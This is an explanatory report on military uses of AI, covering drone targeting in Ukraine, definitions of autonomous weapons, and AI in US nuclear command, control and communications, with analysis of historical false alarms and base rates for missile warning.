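# Military AI in nuclear command, interrogation and autonomous drones: how it is developing and who oversees it

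## What is military AI, and what does human control over it mean?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as finding a tank in aerial video, picking words out of intercepted radio traffic or drafting a report. Much of it has no direct role in using weapons. The uses that cause most concern are those where errors are hard to reverse: warning of a nuclear attack and responding to it, questioning and detaining prisoners, and finding and striking targets with drones. Governments tend to respond to that concern by promising that a human will stay in control. How meaningful that promise is depends on what the software does and on what the human can see and stop at the moment of decision.

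### Rules, classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of military automation follows fixed rules. Engineers write the conditions for action in advance, and the machine checks its sensor readings against them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, lists what it does without operator input during an engagement: it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. A fixed-rule weapon does not learn, and the same readings always produce the same action. This makes it fairly easy to test but unable to handle situations its designers did not anticipate.

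Engineers build a trained classifier by feeding a model many labelled examples rather than writing the rule themselves. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it sorts new examples mostly correctly. The model typically produces a score, such as how likely it is that a patch of an image shows a tank, and somebody has to choose how high the score must be before the system raises a flag. Ukrainian firms train small models of this kind on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips aboard drones, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Similar methods work on sound and text. Ukraine's Zvook system does acoustic reconnaissance, and Griselda, another Ukrainian tool, extracts intelligence from group chats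 and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS says AI replaces 99 percent of the human labour in such work, but its evidence comes largely from interviews with officials and manufacturers, so the figure deserves some suspicion.

A classifier learns whatever patterns its training examples contain, and the enemy keeps changing those patterns with decoys and camouflage, so developers need a steady supply of new data. In 2026 Ukraine's government began letting companies and foreign partners train drone models on combat data, as UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports.

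A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and plan, and it can operate other software as an agent. Its most obvious military use is paperwork. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on the model GPT-4 Turbo, about military uses and had it try some of them. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason, which they treat as a major concern. Delays in its responses also made it less suitable for real-time use. Because GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, the study is better evidence of which work suits these models than of how well current models do it.

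Language models probably don't steer weapons, according to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on the subject at the Pentagon, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). A computer on a drone or missile needs to do one narrow thing reliably, and using a general-purpose model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that it does.

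### Advice and weapons

The same classifier can be part of a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) defines a decision-support system as a computerised tool that displays, combines or analyses data, and sometimes makes recommendations or predictions, to help people decide. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets itself once someone has switched it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the two as separate concerns.

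Horowitz and Kahn divide a military operation into three stages: leaders decide to start it, staffs work out what to hit, and operators use particular weapons against those targets. Decision-support tools are used in the second stage. US Central Command used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. People then decide whether to pass a target on, and the weapon that strikes it may have a great deal of autonomy or none.

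### One drone strike from detection to impact

An attack on an armoured vehicle might begin with a reconnaissance drone streaming video to a crew behind the front. A classifier draws a box around a shape in the video and labels it. Someone decides the vehicle is worth hitting, a commander approves the strike, and an attack drone flies to the vehicle and explodes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* counts three to six people behind a typical strike of this kind in Ukraine, including a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and the commander who approves the strike.

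A person is in the loop if the drone cannot attack until that person has approved the specific target. Many of the steps after approval can still be automated. Odessa Journal describes an interceptor that Ukrainian forces have tried in combat in the Kharkiv region. An operator watches incoming Shahed attack drones, selects one and authorises the engagement, and the interceptor then flies itself to the target, identifies it and locks on. On-board steering through the last stretch before impact, known as terminal guidance, is useful because jamming can cut the radio link. It also means that an operator who has second thoughts may be unable to call off the attack.

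When the person is *on* the loop instead, the drone picks a target vehicle and strikes it unless the supervisor stops it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. For a drone far from its operator, that takes a working link and enough time to look at the picture. If jammers cut the link, the operator can no longer supervise the drone.

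Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2025), written for Ukraine's armed forces, recommends that an autonomous drone that loses contact should return to base, shut down or neutralise itself. This is a sensible safety rule, but it is awkward militarily because the ability to keep operating under jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomy.

When the person is out of the loop, someone launches the drone towards an area and has no further part in what it hits. The best-known claim of such an attack on people is in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with on-board AI and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine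 fields no such weapons. The article also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with the self-guiding interceptor in Kharkiv, so official descriptions are weak evidence for or against the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

### Why approval can be nominal

A rule that requires a person's approval does not by itself ensure that the person exercises judgment. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias. In 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. Stewart and Hinds, who advise the ICRC, quote the later investigation's finding that "operators were trained to trust the system’s software". They also cite research in which false AI outputs made experienced radiologists less accurate, so expertise offers little protection.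 Automation bias is well documented, but neither case involves a modern targeting tool, so they cannot show how strong the bias is among officers who review AI-recommended targets.

Time pressure makes careful human judgement harder. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the general in charge said his forces had lacked the time to establish the "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes around a place and when. Stewart and Hinds cite the strike to dispute the argument that fast software gives commanders more time to be careful. Software can search old footage in seconds, but watching who comes and goes still takes hours. Old footage would also have been misleading that week, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

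The hardest problem to fix seems to be that reviewers see only what the software selected. If a tool reduces a thousand hours of video to forty suspect vehicles, an officer can check all forty conscientiously and still never see the discarded footage, including anything that would have made one of those vehicles look innocent. Someone who approves a plan that software drew up also misses the understanding that comes from making the plan. Errors can pass from one program to the next when the first program's output becomes the second's input, even if the original mistake was small. The Ukrainian guidelines ask for two independent sources on each target where feasible, which helps only if the same software has not filtered both.

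Decision support can still be useful for protecting civilians. The ICRC itself accepts that collecting information faster and more widely could help people make better decisions, and unaided soldiers also get tired and make mistakes. But it is hard to judge how much control a human in the loop had without knowing how much time they had and what else was on the screen.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

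Nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the words "select and engage". The Department of Defense's definition covers any weapon that can do both with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Weapons with a person on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can override them, also count.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on what it means to "select" a target. If an operator sends a homing munition against one particular formation of tanks, the operator has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because the Pentagon does not count a general type as a selected target. The hardware could be identical in both cases. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but a weapon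 intended only for semi-autonomous use does not need that review.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) starts with nearly the same wording but adds how the weapon works. Sensors detect something such as heat, shape or movement, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The definition does not require AI, so it covers landmines as well as guns like the Phalanx and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. It excludes locking on to a target that a person has already chosen.

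The CSIS study, which runs to the end of 2024, found no definition of "autonomous" in Ukrainian law or policy and noted that Ukrainians often used the word for anything unmanned. Ukraine's 2025 guidelines, which are recommended rather than binding, describe an autonomous unmanned system as one that can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also require meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, and their pre-launch checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision. Read strictly, the guidelines therefore forbid using these systems without human intervention, even though that capability is what defines them. However, a superior commander may authorise a launch even if some points on the checklist remain unconfirmed.

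The table applies the three definitions to the same five cases. The entries for Ukraine's guidelines are inferences from their wording.

| Case | Department of Defense | ICRC | Geneva Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous weapon | Probably outside |
| Ship's gun that fires on missiles by itself | Autonomous, usually exempt from senior review | Autonomous weapon | Unclear |
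| Drone that homes in on a vehicle an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
| Drone that hunts for any tank in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Diplomats have argued over single words for the same reason. A UN expert group on these weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty body that decides by consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a dispute in 2025 over adding "identify" to "select and engage", and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from that December, includes all three verbs. If a weapon must do all three to qualify, a state could leave identification to a person and argue that its weapon falls outside the definition. The draft was also explained in a September 2026 session,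 transcribed by the United Nations, as covering a weapon that chooses its own objects within a class of targets.

The last row of the table is now in dispute. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the lethal decision happens in the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, so the Pentagon's definition should cover any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Horowitz and Kahn argue that decision-support tools are not weapon systems, because people decide what to do with the output. Their distinction is reasonable as long as people really do decide. Where human approval has become a formality, the software is in effect choosing the targets, and a rule written for weapons will not cover it.

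Loose vocabulary causes trouble even among specialists. The same CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Horowitz and Kahn partly attribute the Pentagon's 2026 break with the AI company Anthropic to a similar mismatch between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's broader "autonomous weapon systems".

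### From Project Maven to classified networks

- April 2017: The Pentagon starts Project Maven, which applies image classifiers to drone video that analysts have no time to watch. The Maven Smart System later grows out of it.
- February 2020: The Secretary of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI, including that people remain responsible for its use.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012.
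- June and July 2025: Anthropic announces versions of its language model Claude for agencies that work with classified information. The Pentagon then signs contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- January 2026: Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth orders that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts.
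- February and March 2026: Anthropic refuses to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliates. OpenAI agrees to put its models on the department's classified network. In March the Pentagon makes the Maven Smart System a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the department's plans.
- June 2026: President Trump signs a memorandum that gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and no updated text has surfaced publicly.

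## Where does AI enter nuclear command and control?

A state with nuclear weapons needs a way to learn that it is under attack, decide what to do and get orders to its forces, possibly after bombs have hit the capital. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that does this. The American system has more than 250 components, from infrared satellites to telephone lines. The armed services added them piecemeal over about seventy years, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

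NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president, who alone can authorise their use, gives the order, and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because each extra lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely but adds another way for a genuine order to fail.

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command and control system than other nuclear powers do. *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), follows a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American system, from the first signs of trouble to the aftermath. That sequence shows fairly well which steps software already performs and which AI might perform.

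### Detecting a launch

In Hays's scenario, the crisis starts before any missile is launched, when Russia disperses its mobile launchers and intelligence reports detect the move. Trained AI models probably do more at this stage than at any later one. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes computer vision that searches satellite images for mobile launchers and submarines, and language software that can search intelligence reports and diplomatic messages for signs that a rival has changed its alert level. The paper gives few details about who uses which tool, so it is hard to tell how much of their output reaches a president.

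Satellites in the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) are the first to detect a launch, picking up the heat of the missile's engine within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. An intercontinental missile may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and one fired from a nearby submarine only a few minutes.

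Computers have sorted much of the data used for nuclear warning since the 1950s, when a network called SAGE began processing radar data on bombers. The first missile-warning radars filtered cluttered returns automatically because unaided operators could not, and from 1970 satellites used software to recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume. According to Mishra and Reiner, today's warning software still follows rules. It identifies a launch, works out the trajectory and passes the result to people for validation. It is therefore closer to the Phalanx gun than to a trained classifier, and nuclear planners have preferred such software because it is predictable.

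Trained models are still experimental. The Missile Defense Agency has tried AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and Hays reports wider interest in using AI to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. Because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, developers would have to train and test such a model on test firings, space launches and simulations.

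### Turning signals into an assessment

Warning data go to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. After two false alarms there in 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon issued guidance on confirming a warning through two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information. NORAD's Pathfinder, in use by 2021, already does some of this by merging data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, and operators could not see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder as an example of AI in nuclear early warning. But NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so Pathfinder is weak evidence that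 a trained model helps judge whether a ballistic missile attack is real.

Merging data is useful, but it can weaken the two-source rule. If one model combines the satellite and radar readings into a single confidence score for the duty officer, a flaw in the model could distort both sources at once, and the officer would lose the separate confirmation that the rule exists to provide. Hays has a related worry that automation built for speed may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication.

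Certification is another obstacle. SBIRS is nuclear-certified, meaning it has passed a formal process meant to ensure that it performs exactly as intended, even under attack. It is unclear how anyone would establish that for a trained model, whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. The Pentagon is also launching many smaller tracking satellites that may contribute to warning but lack certification. Hays asks how officials should weigh their lower-quality data when an SBIRS alert alone might be enough to wake the president. In practice, software that fuses the data would determine this by how much weight it gives each sensor.

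### Conferring and choosing

If the warning holds up, officers convene a series of scripted calls. The early calls are for assessing the data, a missile attack conference is then held to coordinate the response, and the last call is for overseeing the sending of orders. The participants include the president, the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase containing the war plans and communications equipment. The president can choose a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis.

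Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave more time for these conversations and bring more people into them. Planning software could also model, in near real time, how an adversary might react to each option, or identify an option nobody had raised. These uses are still proposals. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. However, the Pentagon is building similar tools for conventional war.

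The value of a faster assessment depends on when the United States would respond to a nuclear attack, which it deliberately keeps vague. It might launch once it has confirmed an incoming attack, wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole strike before responding. Getting an assessment two minutes sooner helps little if the president is willing to wait, but two minutes could be a large share of the time available if the president means to launch before the missiles land.

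Hays gives a medium risk rating even to software that only ranks incoming reports, because the ranking can bias a decision.

### Sending the order

The president confirms their identity with codes printed on a card, known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several routes at once. Satellites and ordinary radio carry it to bombers and missile crews. Aircraft reach submerged submarines by trailing long antennas that transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act before anything launches. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with an authorised code.

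Proposals for AI at this step mostly concern the network. Software could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than a human operator, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has been developing autonomous cyber-defence programs for critical military networks. AI might also spot anomalies in the authentication process. But a network that reconfigures itself could accidentally disconnect a key person, which would leave authority with whoever was still connected. Designers also made the locks deliberately slow to leave time for a last human check, so a system tuned for speed would defeat part of the locks' purpose.

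### Reporting back

After a nuclear exchange begins, commanders need to know which submarines, missile fields and bombers have survived and whether orders can still reach them. AI could combine satellite and radar data with intercepted signals to estimate the damage in near-real time, and suggest unusual routes for messages when the normal ones have failed. These uses are also only proposals. They would depend partly on sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Most of these sensors are carried on GPS satellites, and Hays finds that their modernisation has lagged. Human checks would be weakest at this stage, since some of the people responsible for them might be dead or out of contact.

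Some uses of AI are not tied to a particular stage of a crisis. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance, in which software learns from past failures to predict when equipment will break, among the support roles that narrow AI already fills. Their only concrete example comes from an Army research laboratory rather than a nuclear system. Hays puts maintenance and training simulators in the lowest risk category, which seems right as long as people still inspect equipment that the software does not flag.

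### Why modernisation brings AI in

NC3 last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. After the Cold War, attention moved to terrorism and the equipment aged. The Pentagon is now replacing much of it as part of a wider renewal of its nuclear forces. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating and modernising those forces would cost $946 billion over ten years (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The dates below come from Cortino and Murphy, except the communications satellite date, which comes from Hays.

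| Job | Current system | Replacement | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches | SBIRS satellites | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites | First launch delayed to 2026; polar satellites in 2028 |
| Protected communications | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | By the 2030s |
| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B aircraft | E-130J | Late 2020s |
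| Airborne command post for national leaders | E-4B aircraft | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |

A trained model is hard to add to old analogue equipment, whose isolation also protects it from some kinds of hacking. The new equipment is digital and increasingly uses internet-like networks, so AI can be added later by changing the software. Hays describes the new communications satellites, for example, as having a modular, open architecture meant to accommodate AI. The growing number of tracking satellites will also produce more data, of more uneven quality, which strengthens the case for sorting it automatically.

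AI could also enter nuclear command and control through conventional forces. The Pentagon is trying to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services through a project called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which relies on AI to fuse data. The project is for conventional war, but Hays considers its core tools directly relevant to NC3. Conventional and nuclear forces already share some equipment. The current protected communications satellites, for example, are nuclear-certified but mostly carry conventional traffic. A tool that the Pentagon buys to manage an ordinary battle could therefore end up handling nuclear messages or warnings without anyone separately deciding to put AI there. This is an inference from how the systems overlap, and no documented case shows it happening.

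Official language has moved in the same direction. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Mishra and Reiner take this as a sign that integration is gaining momentum. Cotton was clearly stating an intention, but his reference to a gap suggests that not much was in place yet, and he was still asking for data scientists.

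### Golden Dome and machine speed

Golden Dome is the missile defense system for the United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Human control would be hardest in its planned layer of orbiting interceptors, which would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes. Satellites need some of that time to detect the launch, and the interceptor needs more to reach its target, which leaves too little for senior officials to confer. People would almost certainly have to set the rules for firing beforehand and then, at most, supervise.

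Machine speed is much easier to justify for shooting down a missile than for launching one in return, but missile defence and nuclear warning share many of the same satellites and radars. Hays describes a future in which AI assigns tracking jobs among American and allied sensors and lets one unit fire using another's data. Software good enough to direct interceptors would be an obvious source for NORAD's warning picture too. A mistake could then affect both defence and warning. By the time the president joined the call, interceptors might already have been fired at a false target, and the firing itself could look like confirmation that the attack was real.

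The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gives two accounts of a meeting that January. An unnamed defence official said the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Anthropic's language model, Claude, to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. Neither account establishes that Claude has had any part in missile defence.

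### Russia, China, Britain and France

The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s. It was designed to let the country strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. Outsiders know about it mainly from former Soviet officers, whose accounts David Hoffman drew on for *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history of the arms race. In those accounts, leaders activate the system during a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the high command is lost, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can launch command rockets that fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the missiles below.

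Perimeter is therefore less automatic than its reputation as a doomsday machine suggests. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version with no humans at all and rejected it. The United States developed its own missile-borne transmitter in 1961, as Cortino and Murphy recount, but Perimeter was distinctive in using sensors to help determine when authority should pass. This is fixed-rule automation of a kind that long predates modern AI. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. Claims that Russia has since added trained models to it are inferred from the general modernisation of Russian forces.

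Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, a government might want to automate some of its retaliation and want its rivals to know.

Much less is public about China. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power describes China's early-warning satellites and radars, and its move towards launching on warning of an attack. That posture would make fast, automated assessment more valuable to Beijing, which is a reason to expect AI in its systems but not evidence that it is there. Hays similarly tells American planners to anticipate more AI in Chinese and Russian NC3.

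Britain uses no software to address the problem that Perimeter was built to solve. Instead, each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. Little is known about how Britain and France use AI in warning, planning or communications.

Britain, France, China and the United States have said that humans will be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper does not list Russia among them. These pledges are about the decision itself, so they reveal little about the software each country uses to inform it.

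### What a ban on AI launch decisions leaves alone

In February 2026 a senior defence official said for the same story that American policy was still to keep a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that no policy under consideration would hand that decision to AI. In 2025 Cotton had made a broader promise to keep people involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", which would seem to cover assessing a warning and sending an order. The narrower wording may not signal any change, since the official was answering a newspaper in the middle of the dispute with Anthropic. Neither statement specifies what the human must see or how long they must have to think.

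In a hypothetical case, a president reads a warning that one model has filtered and scored, picks the option that planning software ranked first and sends the order over a network that a third program has just rerouted. This would meet the 2026 pledge because a human made the decision. It would probably meet the 2025 wording too, as long as an officer approved each step. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told the newspaper that the real question is "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making?"

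A ban on AI launch decisions is comparatively easy to promise because hardly any official openly wants AI to make them. Banning automation throughout NC3 would be unworkable, since missile warning has depended on computers for decades. Useful limits would have to apply to particular steps. For warning, that could mean keeping the satellite and radar assessments separate until a person has seen both. For planning, Hays suggests interfaces that show leaders the trade-offs in several scenarios, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice. Hays also wants independent teams to attack and audit the models before anyone relies on them.

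Hays's high-risk category includes AI that carries out a strike without human authorisation, automated threat assessment by opaque models that leaves leaders less time to decide whether to launch on warning, and crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time. Of these, a launch ban would stop only the first, because a human could still give the order in the other two cases.

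## Does AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

Nobody can measure whether AI has changed the chance of nuclear war, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought one. The debate is instead about how AI could affect the risk. Software could catch errors that people miss, but it could also introduce new ones that go unnoticed. It could give a president more time to think or lead to a quicker decision. Which effect is larger probably depends on where a state uses the software.

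### Fewer mistakes and less hurry

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, makes the optimistic case in a paper published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long argues that a trained model could compare a new warning signal with past launches and consider intelligence, such as an adversary's alert level or the patrol patterns of its forces. Long accepts that the model might also raise false alarms, but thinks this risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the present system. This is the right comparison because the present system has failed before. But the estimate is an expert's guess, since Long gives no error rates for either system.

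Software might also prevent human mistakes. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misidentified the building, and Long thinks using software to help analyze satellite images may make such errors rarer. In 2007 a US Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and nobody noticed they were missing for more than a day. A program that tracked weapons and their paperwork could plausibly have caught the mistake.

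Long also suggests software that reroutes orders through a damaged network, which may be the optimists' best argument. A president who trusts that an order will still get through after the first bombs land has less reason to launch on a warning alone. Reducing this pressure to act quickly seems much more valuable than helping everyone work more efficiently under it.

### False confidence and lost time

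*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, is not hostile to military AI, but he fears that leaders will have false confidence in information that AI has shaped, often without their knowledge.

A language model might summarise reports for staff planning conventional operations and overstate how many missile units have left their bases. An analyst could copy that claim into a wider assessment that informs the nuclear options. By the time a president reads the assessment, everyone may have forgotten that a model wrote the claim. Automation bias makes the problem worse, especially under extreme time pressure. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

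An enemy could also cause the error deliberately. Shanahan describes faked audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis, and disinformation written by language models to distort the indicators that warning staffs watch. This weakens Long's argument for feeding more kinds of data into the warning system. Someone with a laptop would find it hard to fool an infrared satellite, but easier to fool a model that also processes intercepted messages and news reports.

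Speed is the other worry. At the roundtable for which Long wrote, one panellist argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow. Time saved by software reduces the risk only if leaders use it to think. Planners could just as easily use it to respond faster, and a rival who expects this may shorten its own deliberations.

Shanahan concludes that the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in launching, probably outweigh the benefits, but sees value in AI for early warning, arms-control verification and warhead safety. Long places AI that redesigns attacks in real time among the riskier uses. They disagree more about whether people would notice when a better warning system was wrong than about nuclear AI in general.

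### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had let data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and stood down within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

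A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor readings would have caught the mistake at once, though it would hardly have needed AI. A trained model that received only the exercise data might have made things worse, because its training would have relied partly on simulations and the fake attack would have looked very much like what it had learned to recognise.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip put stray digits into messages that should have reported zero incoming missiles. The numbers jumped around and differed from one command centre to another. Bomber crews started their engines before officers worked out that the attack was not real. Of the three cases, this one best supports the optimists, because software is good at spotting data that make no physical sense, although ordinary error-checking code could also have caught the error.

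The 1983 alarm was harder to dismiss because the fault was in the sensing itself. On 26 September, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was not sure. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* that Petrov doubted the United States would start a war with five missiles, distrusted the new satellite system and had no confirmation from radar. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

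A model trained on enough examples of glare might not have raised that alarm. But the satellites were new and the alignment of sun, cloud and sensor was unusual, so there may have been few such examples. Adding intelligence as an input, as Long proposes, could have wrongly raised the score. Less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. A model that used political tension as evidence could have rated an attack as more likely than Petrov did.

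These cases are evidence for using software to check other machines and against letting it replace the person who asks whether an attack makes sense. But they don't prove that people are reliable, since a different officer might have reported the 1983 warning to his superiors as real.

### What one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system examines 10,000 events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and glare. It wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless events and detects 99 percent of real attacks. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

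- False alarms per year: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1
- Real alarms per year: 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099
- Chance that an alarm is real: 0.00099 ÷ (1 + 0.00099), or about 0.1 percent

The system correctly dismisses 99.99 percent of harmless events, yet roughly 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last two rows, a second sensor, which also detects 99 percent of real attacks, must confirm the alarm.

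| Change | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| System detects every real attack | 1 | 0.1% |
| System wrongly flags 1 event in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| System wrongly flags 1 event in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Independent second sensor repeats 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 0.001 | About 50% |
| Second sensor shares a flaw and repeats 1 false alarm in 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

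In this example, better detection barely changes the result. A lower false-positive rate, which optimists hope AI will bring, helps a lot. An independent second check helps more than making the first sensor a hundred times more accurate, but most of that benefit disappears if the two checks can fail together. The Pentagon's two-source rule depends on its sources being independent.

Greater accuracy also gives officers more reason to trust the system in general and less practice at doubting it. When false alarms happen once a year, every experienced officer has seen several and knows to be suspicious. If they happened only once a century, probably nobody on duty would have seen one, although an alarm would still be about ten times more likely to be false than real.

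The calculation also changes in a crisis. Suppose the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 for one week. That week would bring an average of about 0.02 false alarms and 0.01 real ones, so an alarm would have about a one-in-three chance of being real. It would still probably be false, but few advisers would be likely to calmly tell a president that.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate has little need to act on an uncertain alarm. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks give it that ability because they are hard to find. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably would weaken confidence in retaliation and encourage pre-emptive strikes. The attacker might think it could destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons, and the defender might launch early for fear of losing them.

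An attacker would have to track nearly all of a country's mobile launchers and submarines continuously and strike them at about the same time, because a launcher can drive away before a missile arrives and a submarine keeps moving. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of tracking and destroying each. The chance of destroying all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent. Few leaders would accept the remaining chance, about one in three, that at least one survives, since a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

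This illustration somewhat understates the risk because it treats the four searches as independent. A breakthrough in detection might expose all the submarines at once. A country with only one submarine on patrol is also in a much worse position than one with four.

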